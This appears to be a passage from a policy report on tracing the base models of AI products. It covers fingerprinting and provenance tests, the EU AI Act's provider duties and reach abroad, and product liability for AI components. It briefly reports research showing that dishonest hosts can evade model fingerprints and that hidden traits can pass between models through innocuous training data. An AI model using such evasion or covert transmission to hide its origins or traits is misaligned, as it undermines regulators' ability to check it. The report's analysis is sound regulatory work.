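A regulator that cannot get a model's weights can still send prompts to the product. A developer can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint, training the model to give a particular odd answer to a secret prompt. An unrelated model is extremely unlikely to give the same answer. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in a version of Meta's Llama without making it less useful, and the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025).

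Later in 2025, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, by Nasery, Contente and colleagues, examined ten fingerprinting schemes and found that a dishonest host could evade all ten while keeping the model useful. So although a match is strong evidence of descent, the lack of one proves little. Regulators also need the developer's cooperation. Moonshot has a commercial reason to plant fingerprints, since it wants licence fees from large hosts, but no obvious reason to give American regulators the secret prompts.

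Other tests compare models' ordinary answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena send the same prompts to a suspected parent and child and check whether the two choose the same next word more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 real models, the test found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 700 times as many, so the rates may not hold for it.

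Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues developed a more exact test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). A model memorises data from late in its training best, so the order of its training data leaves a trace that fine-tuning does not easily erase. The researchers tested whether a suspect model predicted a base model's late training documents better than its early ones, using more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of matching so closely.

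At that threshold the test would almost never wrongly flag a company's model, but it missed up to one in seven descendants. It also requires the developer's record of the order in which it used its training data, which Pythia's and OLMo's developers publish but Alibaba and Moonshot do not.

### Distilled models

Distillation is much harder to detect because the distilled model, or student, has its own weights, and comparing them with its teacher's usually reveals nothing.

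In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained small "student" models on the outputs of larger "teacher" models for tasks such as summarising and answering questions, then tried to identify each student's teacher from the student's writing. Shared words and phrases were an unreliable guide. Sentence structure was a better one, because students imitated their teachers' habits. The researchers assumed that the teacher was one of a fixed set of candidates, which an inspector could not count on.

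Resemblance can also have an innocent cause. In March 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that its classifier attributed 74.2% of the texts it tested from DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI's models. DeepSeek may have trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but R1 may also have picked up its style from the many ChatGPT texts on the web. As Qwen's writing spreads online, American models could come to resemble it in the same way.

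The best results depend on the teacher model's operator having put a hidden statistical mark in its text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that an examiner with the student model's weights could detect training on marked text even when it made up only 5% of the training data.

### When a third of the flags are wrong

Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 AI products, of which 1,000 use a listed model. The test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 900 products correctly and 450 wrongly, so a third of the flagged products don't use the listed model. It also misses 100 products that do.

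The share of false flags depends on how common the listed model is:

| Products using the listed model, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 4,000 | 3,600 | 300 | 8% |

So the accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured would probably fall in a market where descendants were rarer than among their test models.

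A list of many models makes this worse. DoorDash alone had approved 25 Chinese model families. If a regulator ran a separate test for each family, and each test wrongly flagged 5% of products independently of the others, 72% of products descended from none of the families would fail at least one test. Keeping the total near 5% would require each test to wrongly flag only 0.2% of products, but a stricter test also misses more real descendants.

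A flag from an outside test should therefore start an inquiry, not decide it. The 1,350 flagged companies could submit their weights for direct comparison. Even if that comparison wrongly matched 3.3% of unrelated models, only about 15 of the 450 innocent companies would fail both tests, assuming the two tests did not tend to make the same mistakes. The other 435 would be cleared, but they would still have had to pay for a response.

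Passing the outside test is poor evidence of innocence. A company that knowingly used a listed model would still pass one time in ten, and could improve its odds if it could choose the laboratory. The regulator should choose the test and also require records.

### How much of the customs model carries over

The Act's main idea is that whoever profits from a product must be able to show where it came from, and this applies easily to AI. Tracing is also easier for the integrator than for the importer, because the integrator usually knows which model it downloaded, as Anysphere did with Kimi, while the importer may have to trace cotton back to a farm through several intermediaries.

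But that also weakens the case for a presumption. Congress reversed the burden of proof because American officials could not investigate in Xinjiang, whereas they can demand documents from a company in San Francisco. Requiring domestic integrators to disclose their base models, with penalties for lying, might work nearly as well and would cost innocent companies much less. A presumption makes more sense where officials cannot get answers, such as when a foreign supplier refuses to name its base model.

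AI regulators also have no equivalent of the port, where customs officers can hold goods until the importer answers. The government could withhold a contract or require cloud providers to check large customers, but most private software sales go through no official check. Without a checkpoint, the presumption would matter only after someone complained or investigated.

The Act's phrase "wholly or in part" would be too broad for AI. Read literally, it could cover a model that learned from a single public dataset containing some of Qwen's answers. A rule limited to models that inherit a listed model's weights would make violations easier to prove and would match at least some of the risk. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with a hidden preference, such as a liking for owls, generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers picked up the preference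 when the two shared a base model, but generally not otherwise. Visible faults, such as insecure code, can still pass through distillation, but ordinary testing is more likely to find them.

An importer can also concede that its goods came from Xinjiang and still win by proving that nobody was forced to make them. A presumption about a product's base model would have no such exception unless Congress wrote one. Congress could let a product built on Qwen stay on sale if the product passed security tests suited to its use. Without that exception, Airbnb would have to replace its support assistant even if the model had no flaw.

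Courts may also be less tolerant of such a presumption outside import law. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to import goods, which gives Congress wide freedom at the border. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), it struck down a California procedure that made taxpayers prove they had not advocated overthrowing the government, because the burden of proof would deter lawful speech. A presumption against publishing modified weights could fail for the same reason if courts treated weights as speech, though one against selling an insurance tool would be easier to defend.

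## Product certification under the EU AI Act, including outputs made abroad

European product law also requires sellers to prove that a product is safe before it goes on sale. The requirement is the same wherever the product comes from, so a company could sell a tool built on Alibaba's Qwen on the same terms as one built on an American model. The system covers toys, lifts and medical devices, and from December 2027 it will cover AI that helps decide, for example, who gets a loan or a job.

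### The CE mark

Each European product law sets its requirements in general terms. The rules on medical devices, for instance, forbid a device that endangers patients when doctors use it as intended. Standards bodies turn these requirements into measurable tests. As the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, it requests a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A maker that follows such a "harmonised standard" gets a rebuttable presumption that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption helps the maker, unlike the one in the Uyghur forced-labour law, which works against the importer. DQS's *Updated EU harmonised standards under MDR* describes additions to the list of harmonised standards for medical devices from June 2026, including some on the biological evaluation of devices.

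Before selling a product, the maker carries out a conformity assessment, in which it compiles a technical file with the design, a risk analysis and test results, and checks the product against the requirements. A wheelchair manufacturer does this alone, but a pacemaker manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent testing organisation appointed by a national government, to review the design and audit the factory. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, without prior approval from a government office.

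Certification by a notified body is slow. In surveys for the Commission, these bodies have typically reported waits of 13 to 18 months for a medical device certificate. When the EU tightened its device rules in 2021, there were too few notified bodies to recertify everything already on the market, so in 2023 lawmakers extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for the rest.

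A foreign maker of medical devices must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who holds the documents and answers to officials. The importer must check the mark and the paperwork and add its own name and address. National market surveillance authorities therefore always have someone in the EU to pursue, and they can demand the file, test samples, and order a company to withdraw a product from shops or recall it from customers.

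The system's weakness is that a product can change after its assessment. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had a certified quality system for its breast implants, but it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the notified body's announced visits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. Medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. Replacing the model inside a certified software product is much easier than changing the silicone used in a factory.

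### Which AI needs the mark

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies this system to "high-risk" AI. An AI system qualifies if it is a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment, or a safety component of one. Software that looks for tumours in scans is an example. An AI system also qualifies if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, hiring and essential services. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives the example of credit scoring that denies people loans.

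Most AI is outside both categories. When the European Commission drafted the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The list can also leave out uses that matter as much as those it contains. It includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims handling. The Chicago company's claims tool, built on Kimi K3, might therefore need no CE mark in Europe, even though a wrongly refused claim can hurt a patient more than a high premium.

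The Act treats a model as a component of an AI system, not as a system in itself, so the weights of Kimi K3 need no CE mark. The duties fall on the "provider", which is usually the integrator.

A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. For almost every use in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need assessment by a notified body. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5 to 9% of the system's price, but the estimate predates the spread of large language models and leaves out the cost of setting up a quality management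 system.

Other companies in the chain have lighter duties.

| Role | Who it is | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name | Assess the system, write the technical file, sign the declaration, add the CE mark, register the system, monitor it and correct faults |
| Authorised representative | Someone in the EU with a written mandate from a foreign provider | Check and keep the documents, give them to authorities, and end the mandate if the provider breaks the law |
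| Importer | The EU company that first puts a foreign provider's system on the EU market | Check the assessment, the documents and the mark, and add its own name |
| Distributor | Any later reseller | Check the mark, declaration and instructions, and stop selling a system it has reason to doubt |
| Deployer | Whoever uses the system in its work | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps decide about them |

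The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) excludes anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity" from its definition of a deployer. The Act thus separates private from commercial use in much the same way as the other rules in this field. As a deployer, a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must also assess how the system could affect their fundamental rights before first using it.

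### How an integrator becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company can take on the provider's duties without having built the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarise the three ways this happens. The company may put its name on a high-risk system already on the market, make a "substantial modification" to one, or change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

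A Polish software house that resells an American hiring tool under its own brand becomes the provider in the first way, though the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract. A bank that uses a general chat assistant to rank loan applicants from their files becomes a provider in the third way.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Replacing the base model in a scoring tool would very likely qualify, and the system would then need a new conformity assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that AI systems change frequently, so providers face this problem routinely. They can reduce it by describing expected changes in the original assessment. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should help companies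 judge whether ordinary fine-tuning is a substantial modification.

When a new company becomes the provider of a system, the original provider is no longer responsible for that system as its provider but must help the new one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that this help involves technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Every provider of a general-purpose assistant therefore has a reason to prohibit such uses, and a bank that ignores the prohibition takes on all the provider's duties with no right to assistance.

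Under the Commission's draft, an assistant would itself count as high-risk if the provider's marketing presents it as suitable for anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A sentence in the terms of service ruling out such uses would not be enough if the sales material shows the assistant sorting job applications. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

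### A bank that runs an open-weight model

Suppose a bank in Lisbon downloads a Qwen model under the Apache licence, fine-tunes it on past loans, and runs it on its own servers to score credit applicants. Because the bank developed the system for its own use, it is both provider and deployer.

The Act's exemption for free and open-source AI does not cover the bank when it uses a loan-scoring tool on real applicants. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems. It also does not cover prohibited systems or those subject to the Act's transparency duties. A programmer who publishes a free loan-scoring tool as a hobby may well be exempt, because placing a product on the market means supplying it commercially.

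Developers of general-purpose models normally have to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. A separate exemption removes this duty if they publish the weights under a free and open licence and the model poses no systemic risk. Alibaba would therefore not have to give the Lisbon bank documentation for a smaller Qwen model, and the bank would have to show that its system was built with suitable data while knowing little about Qwen's training data. The bank can document its own fine-tuning data and test the finished system on past applicants, including for discrimination. For a credit tool, such tests probably reveal more than a description of trillions of words of training text, but the bank could not provide records of the original data if an authority insisted on them.

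Moonshot would find it harder to use this exemption for Kimi K3. The Commission does not regard a licence as open if it requires some users to obtain a separate commercial licence, as K3's does for large hosts. K3 also probably exceeds the training-compute threshold for systemic risk. Adapting K3 would not make the bank the developer of a new general-purpose model, since the Commission generally applies that status only when the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

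Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies a component to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. The July 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to the list of components and made breaches subject to fines. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, this rule would require the Lisbon bank to have a written agreement with Alibaba about a file it downloaded for free. It is uncertain whether publishing a file counts as supplying it to the bank. A cautious bank could get the model from a host that will sign such an agreement, which would give regulators another company to question.

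The technical file must also describe any pre-trained tools from third parties and how the provider used or modified them. A European supervisor could therefore learn which base model the bank had used, whereas Cursor's customers could not easily find out which one Composer 2 used. But the file goes to authorities, not to the public. A general coding tool such as Cursor would also not normally be high-risk, so it would not need a file.

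### What "used in the Union" means

If a bank tried to avoid these requirements by having someone else do the scoring abroad, the Act could still apply. Besides companies that sell AI in the EU and deployers located there, it covers providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The software itself does not have to be sold or run in Europe.

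The Act does not define "used". *Recital 22*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), states that the rule on outputs made abroad is meant to prevent circumvention and protect people in the Union. Its example is a European company that hires a foreign one, whose AI system processes data from the Union and sends back the result. But the recital refers to output that "is intended to be used in the Union", which is narrower in one respect than output that is "used" there. If a Brazilian provider's customer secretly forwards a score to Paris, the output is used in the Union even though the provider never intended it. A recital can guide a court's reading of an article but cannot replace the article's words.

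The European Commission has adopted a reading between the two. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (July 2026) exclude incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised later use, if nothing else connects the company to the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* adds that the market surveillance authority would judge each case. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) regards the clarification as commercially significant for US organisations operating in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and they interpret the Act's rules on disclosing AI-generated content, not those on high-risk systems. But the same scope clause governs both sets of rules, so it would be odd for "used" to have two meanings.

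The most natural test is whether somebody in the EU relies on the output and the foreign company could have foreseen it. One case remains difficult, in which a bank in Singapore scores an online loan application from a woman in Lisbon and rejects it. The bank used the score in Singapore, but the person it harmed was in the EU. The recital's aim of protecting people in the EU supports applying the Act, while the word "used" supports it less clearly. If the bank advertises loans in Portugal, a court would probably regard the score as used there.

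### Scores bought from a firm abroad

The Lisbon bank's outsourcing is a clearer case. The bank sends each applicant's file to a firm in Singapore, which runs its own AI system and returns a number that the bank uses in Lisbon to decide on the application. The output is used in the Union under any reading, so the Act covers the firm.

The firm's exact duties are less clear. A provider must complete its conformity assessment before it places a system on the market or puts it into service. The Act defines both steps as happening in the Union, and neither happens in Recital 22's example. The duty to appoint an authorised representative, which Freshfields describes as a role for foreign providers, also depends on making a system available on the EU market. There is no importer either, since nobody has imported a system. So the clause extends the law to the Singapore firm but may not require the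 representative or importer who would normally answer for it in Europe. A court could read the steps more broadly to serve the recital's purpose, but the firm would have an argument against that reading.

It is also uncertain whether the bank is a deployer, because a deployer uses an AI system "under its authority". If the bank's staff log in to the firm's tool, enter an applicant's data and read the result, the bank is using the system. The firm has then also made the system available in the Union, and the ordinary rules apply. If the bank only receives a list of numbers, it can argue that the firm, not the bank, used the AI, but a regulator could respond that the bank chose the applicants, supplied the data and perhaps set the criteria. Treating the bank as a deployer in both cases seems better, since otherwise it could avoid a deployer's duties by asking for a spreadsheet instead of a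 login.

In 2023 the Court of Justice refused to let a similar division of work undermine data protection law. A bank had denied a German woman a loan after receiving a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, because splitting the work between two companies would otherwise have left the applicant without protection. The ruling interprets a different law, but its reasoning would also help an authority that wanted to hold the Singapore firm responsible under the AI Act.

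### A consultant's report

A consultant in Toronto might use a chat assistant to draft a market study for a client in Milan, whose managers read it and act on it. Because the assistant's text is used in the EU, and the consultant knew it would be, she is a deployer within the Act's scope on a plain reading.

She has few obligations as a result. A market study is not on the high-risk list, and disclosure duties on text mostly concern material published to inform the public. She must take measures to support AI literacy among any staff who use the tool, though the 2026 amendment made this duty less demanding. People who fear that the clause would regulate every foreign professional who uses AI may be right about its scope, but they overestimate the burden.

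That changes if the Milan client asks her to rank 200 job applicants. Recruitment is on the list, so if she uses a general assistant to do the ranking, she has changed its purpose and could become the provider of a high-risk system. She would then need a technical file, a quality management system and a conformity assessment for one contract. If she reads the assistant's ranking but writes her own, she can say that the client used her judgement and not the assistant's output. An authority would have trouble disproving this, particularly if she kept no record of her prompts. The authority could get better evidence from the Milan client, which has to explain to rejected applicants how it chose.

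### Dates, standards and fines

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Act originally set them for August 2026 and 2027, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and general enforcement |
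| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

Under the amendment, a high-risk system already in use when its date arrives stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. If the Lisbon bank starts scoring loans in November 2027, it can delay compliance until it significantly changes the system's design. An open-weight model makes this easier, because the bank can keep the same file for years. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to keep old models, which may be less accurate or have flaws that newer versions have fixed.

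The EU postponed the duties largely because the standards and authorities were not ready. The Commission requested standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, the bodies that wrote the standard, describes it as part of a broader suite. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The other standards were still in development, including those on matters such as data and accuracy, where providers most need to know what is good enough.

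A provider can comply without a standard but has to justify its own methods, which is expensive for a small company. The Commission had proposed delaying the duties until the standards and guidance were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, as CERRE explains, so the duties will take effect in December 2027 even if the standards aren't ready.

Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported in early 2026 that several member states were also late and had yet to name their enforcement bodies. The amendment lets many notified bodies that already certify regulated products assess the AI in them as well, provided they apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. This is meant to avoid a shortage of assessors like the one that delayed medical device certificates. The Commission may also relax some AI Act duties where product laws already give equal protection.

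A company that breaches its duties as a provider, importer or deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. At the 3% rate, a bank with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, and a Singapore scoring firm with 20 staff and €2 million in turnover up to €60,000.

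Authorities can also order a company to correct a system, withdraw it or stop using it. Such an order may matter more than a fine to a bank that has built its lending around one tool.

### Whether the clause can work abroad

One objection to the output clause is that nobody can enforce it. A firm in Singapore without European staff or assets can ignore a letter from a Portuguese regulator. The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office new powers over some AI systems, including on-site inspections, but the Office can inspect only premises "located in the Union". If the firm doesn't have to appoint a representative, the authority may not have a European address to write to. A rule that can't be enforced against foreign companies burdens only the careful ones, which comply anyway.

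The usual reply is that authorities can pursue the Singapore firm's customer instead. The Lisbon bank has a licence, a supervisor and much more to lose. It can require the technical file and the right to audit in its contract, just as American importers demand records from cotton mills. This argument is largely convincing for banks. The EU's law on digital resilience in finance already requires them to secure audit rights over technology suppliers that support important functions, including suppliers abroad. Consumer credit rules due to apply from November 2026 will let applicants whom a bank has assessed automatically ask for a person to review the decision.

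The reply is weaker in other sectors. A hotel chain in Lisbon that buys shortlists of job candidates from a recruiter in Manila has no equivalent supervisor, and whether it is a deployer depends on the same argument about authority. Even if it is one, the Act does not expressly require private deployers to check for a CE mark, as importers and distributors must. The chain would have to follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs, but it could easily assume these duties were the recruiter's.

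The Act already has a stronger rule for public authorities, which may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's public register. Lawmakers could extend that rule to private companies and apply it to purchased scores and shortlists as well as to software. The hotel chain would then have to check that the recruiter's system is registered before relying on the list. If it didn't, an authority could fine it without contacting anyone in Manila.

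## Liability of the European seller for an AI component made elsewhere

Fines under the AI Act go to the state, so a person hurt by a faulty product has to sue for compensation. The EU has just rewritten the law that makes such lawsuits easier. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December.

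Liability is strict, so the claimant has to prove only damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Under the old rules, lawyers disputed whether software was a product, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). The new rules expressly include software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

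### Whom an injured person can sue

| Defendant | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a company that sells the product under its own name | Always, wherever it is based |
| Maker of a defective component | If the manufacturer built the component in, or agreed to it, and it made the product defective |
| Importer | If the manufacturer of the product or component is outside the EU |
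| Authorised representative | The same |
| Fulfilment provider, which stores, packs or ships goods for others | Only if the EU has no importer or representative |
| Distributor, such as a shop | Only if the claimant can't identify any of the above in the EU, and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, and only if an average consumer would think the platform was selling the product itself or controlled the seller |

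The claimant can sue the first four together, and each owes the full amount. The others are fallbacks. If a voice-controlled heater from Shenzhen sets fire to a flat in Hamburg, the tenant can sue the maker in China, but would do better to sue the importer in Rotterdam, whose assets a German judgment can reach.

Someone harmed by a physical product such as a heater can almost always claim from a company in the EU. EUbusiness says the rules always ensure this, but they may not when software is sold directly from abroad. A firm in Singapore that sells a chatbot through its own website needs no importer or warehouse in the EU, and it may have no representative there either. The victim could then sue only the Singapore firm.

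### Free models in paid products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product, for example by putting a hobbyist's published AI model in an appliance, the manufacturer is liable for defects in the software. According to the preamble, the original developer is not liable because they never placed a product on the market.

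It is unclear whether Alibaba is as well protected from liability as the hobbyist. Uploading software to a public repository doesn't normally count as putting it on the market, but it does if the upload is part of a commercial activity, which can include supplying a product for free. Alibaba gives Qwen away but sells cloud services, so its uploads may be commercial. Moonshot has a weaker case for the exemption because it charges large hosts of Kimi K3. The preamble also describes open-source software as software whose source code is public, and a weights file doesn't fit that description well. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) proposes exempting only genuine non-commercial research, which would exclude both companies.

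Only some deployers of modified models bear liability under the Directive, although Gomes states the rule without this limit. A clinic counts as a manufacturer if it develops its own symptom checker and uses it on patients, but not if it uses one it bought. In that case, its patients may still have other claims against it.

### A fire in a kitchen

Suppose a company in Bologna sells an oven with a voice assistant that runs a small Qwen model. The owner asks the assistant to keep dinner warm, but the model sets the oven to its maximum temperature and starts a kitchen fire.

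The oven is the product and Qwen is a component. The company chose and installed the model, so it is liable for the defect as if it had trained the model. The owner can probably rely on the presumption of defectiveness for obvious malfunctions, and can claim for damage to the kitchen but not to the oven.

The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company knew, and engineers have known for years that language models misread instructions. The company also can't blame a later update that it supplied or approved. If Alibaba had published a safer version and the company could have installed it remotely but didn't, that failure could make the oven defective. An attacker's involvement wouldn't reduce the company's liability.

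The company could try to recover its loss from Alibaba. Even if a court decided that Alibaba had supplied Qwen commercially, Alibaba could avoid liability by proving that the oven's design caused the problem. It would have a good argument, which the company should have expected, because the company had let a language model control the temperature without a fixed limit.

### Bad advice from a medical chatbot

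Suppose a company in Dublin fine-tunes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and sells it as a symptom checker. A man with chest pain uses it and gets a diagnosis of indigestion. He stays at home and suffers permanent heart damage.

The man's first difficulty is that information does not count as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not defective even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The Dublin company would argue that its chatbot, too, only gave bad advice. The man would answer that the advice was the output of running software, and that the Directive covers harm caused by running software. His answer seems stronger for a tool that people buy to assess symptoms than for a general assistant, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new law.

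If the chatbot is a product, a disclaimer won't protect the company from liability, since warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. To connect the advice to his injury, the man must still show that he would otherwise have gone to hospital and that treatment would have helped.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant can't see inside the chatbot, so the Directive helps him get evidence. Once he has made his claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include the conversation log, the test results and the name of the base model. The company may have to compile new documents, and the court can restrict who sees trade secrets. But the order covers only evidence the company has, and it won't have Z.ai's training records.

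The court must also presume a defect if the company withholds evidence that it has to disclose, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A missing log can lead to this presumption if the law requires one. The AI Act's logging duty for AI in medical devices applies only from August 2028, so until then the claimant would have to rely on a breach of medical device law. Once the claimant has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such defects.

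A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. He does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes proof hard. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including psychological harm that a doctor has certified), damage to property not used exclusively for work, loss of data not used for work, and the resulting costs, such as lost income. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies. The Directive forbids liability caps and contract terms that exclude liability towards the victim. Claimants have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and the liable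 company, and normally ten years at most from the product's release.

Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under this law. If a bank in Lisbon refuses a woman a loan because of a faulty score, she cannot claim compensation under it. Neither can a business whose database is deleted by an AI coding tool. The law therefore excludes many of the harms that worry people most about AI in lending and hiring.

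The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for it back, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, but the Act offers victims no compensation. The woman in Lisbon would therefore have to rely on national law or data protection law. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a further concern about harm that AI agents cause during testing. The product liability rules don't cover a model that has not yet been placed on the market or put into service.

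### Checking components under the Cyber Resilience Act

While the product liability rules apply after an injury, the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation on connected devices and software, requires manufacturers to check components beforehand. They must take care that third-party components do not compromise a product's security, and the Act expressly includes free open-source components from non-commercial developers. They must also keep a machine-readable list of at least the main software components and report any flaw they find in a component to whoever maintains it.

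Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The component duties apply from 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. A German parliamentary committee approved the country's implementing bill in October, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026).

The Bologna company would have to check Qwen for known flaws and test how the assistant behaves under attack. If it skipped this and a hacker then used the assistant to start a fire, the owner could cite this breach of the Act to have the court presume a defect. The Act exempts medical devices, which have their own rules, so it may not apply to the Dublin chatbot.

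### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 in late summer. The table also includes later news from Germany, Austria and Sweden.

| Latest known position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia, Germany |
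| Draft law | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Sweden's proposed start date is 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

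A directive doesn't by itself bind private companies. If a country is late in writing the Directive into national law, a victim there would have to sue under the old law, which judges must read in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allows. The man with heart damage might therefore have a weaker claim in Dublin than in Berlin.

National laws will also differ in content. Finland will not let companies argue that nobody could have discovered a defect, which could matter for models whose behaviour surprises their developers. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", though Reed Smith doubts that the Directive permits this.

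### Insurance

A company can insure against these claims, but the Directive does not require it to. A notice to German insurance brokers, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), warns that the new law may leave businesses with gaps in their cover. Reed Smith advises companies to check the exclusions in their product, cyber and professional liability policies, because all three could fail to cover a claim over a chatbot's advice.

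Some insurers want less exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. Others sell cover specifically for AI, as the German reinsurer Munich Re has done since 2018. There have been no claims under the new liability, so it is too early to tell how European insurers will price it. In its first review, due by December 2030, the Commission must examine whether insurance is available.

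### Whether liability leads to safer products

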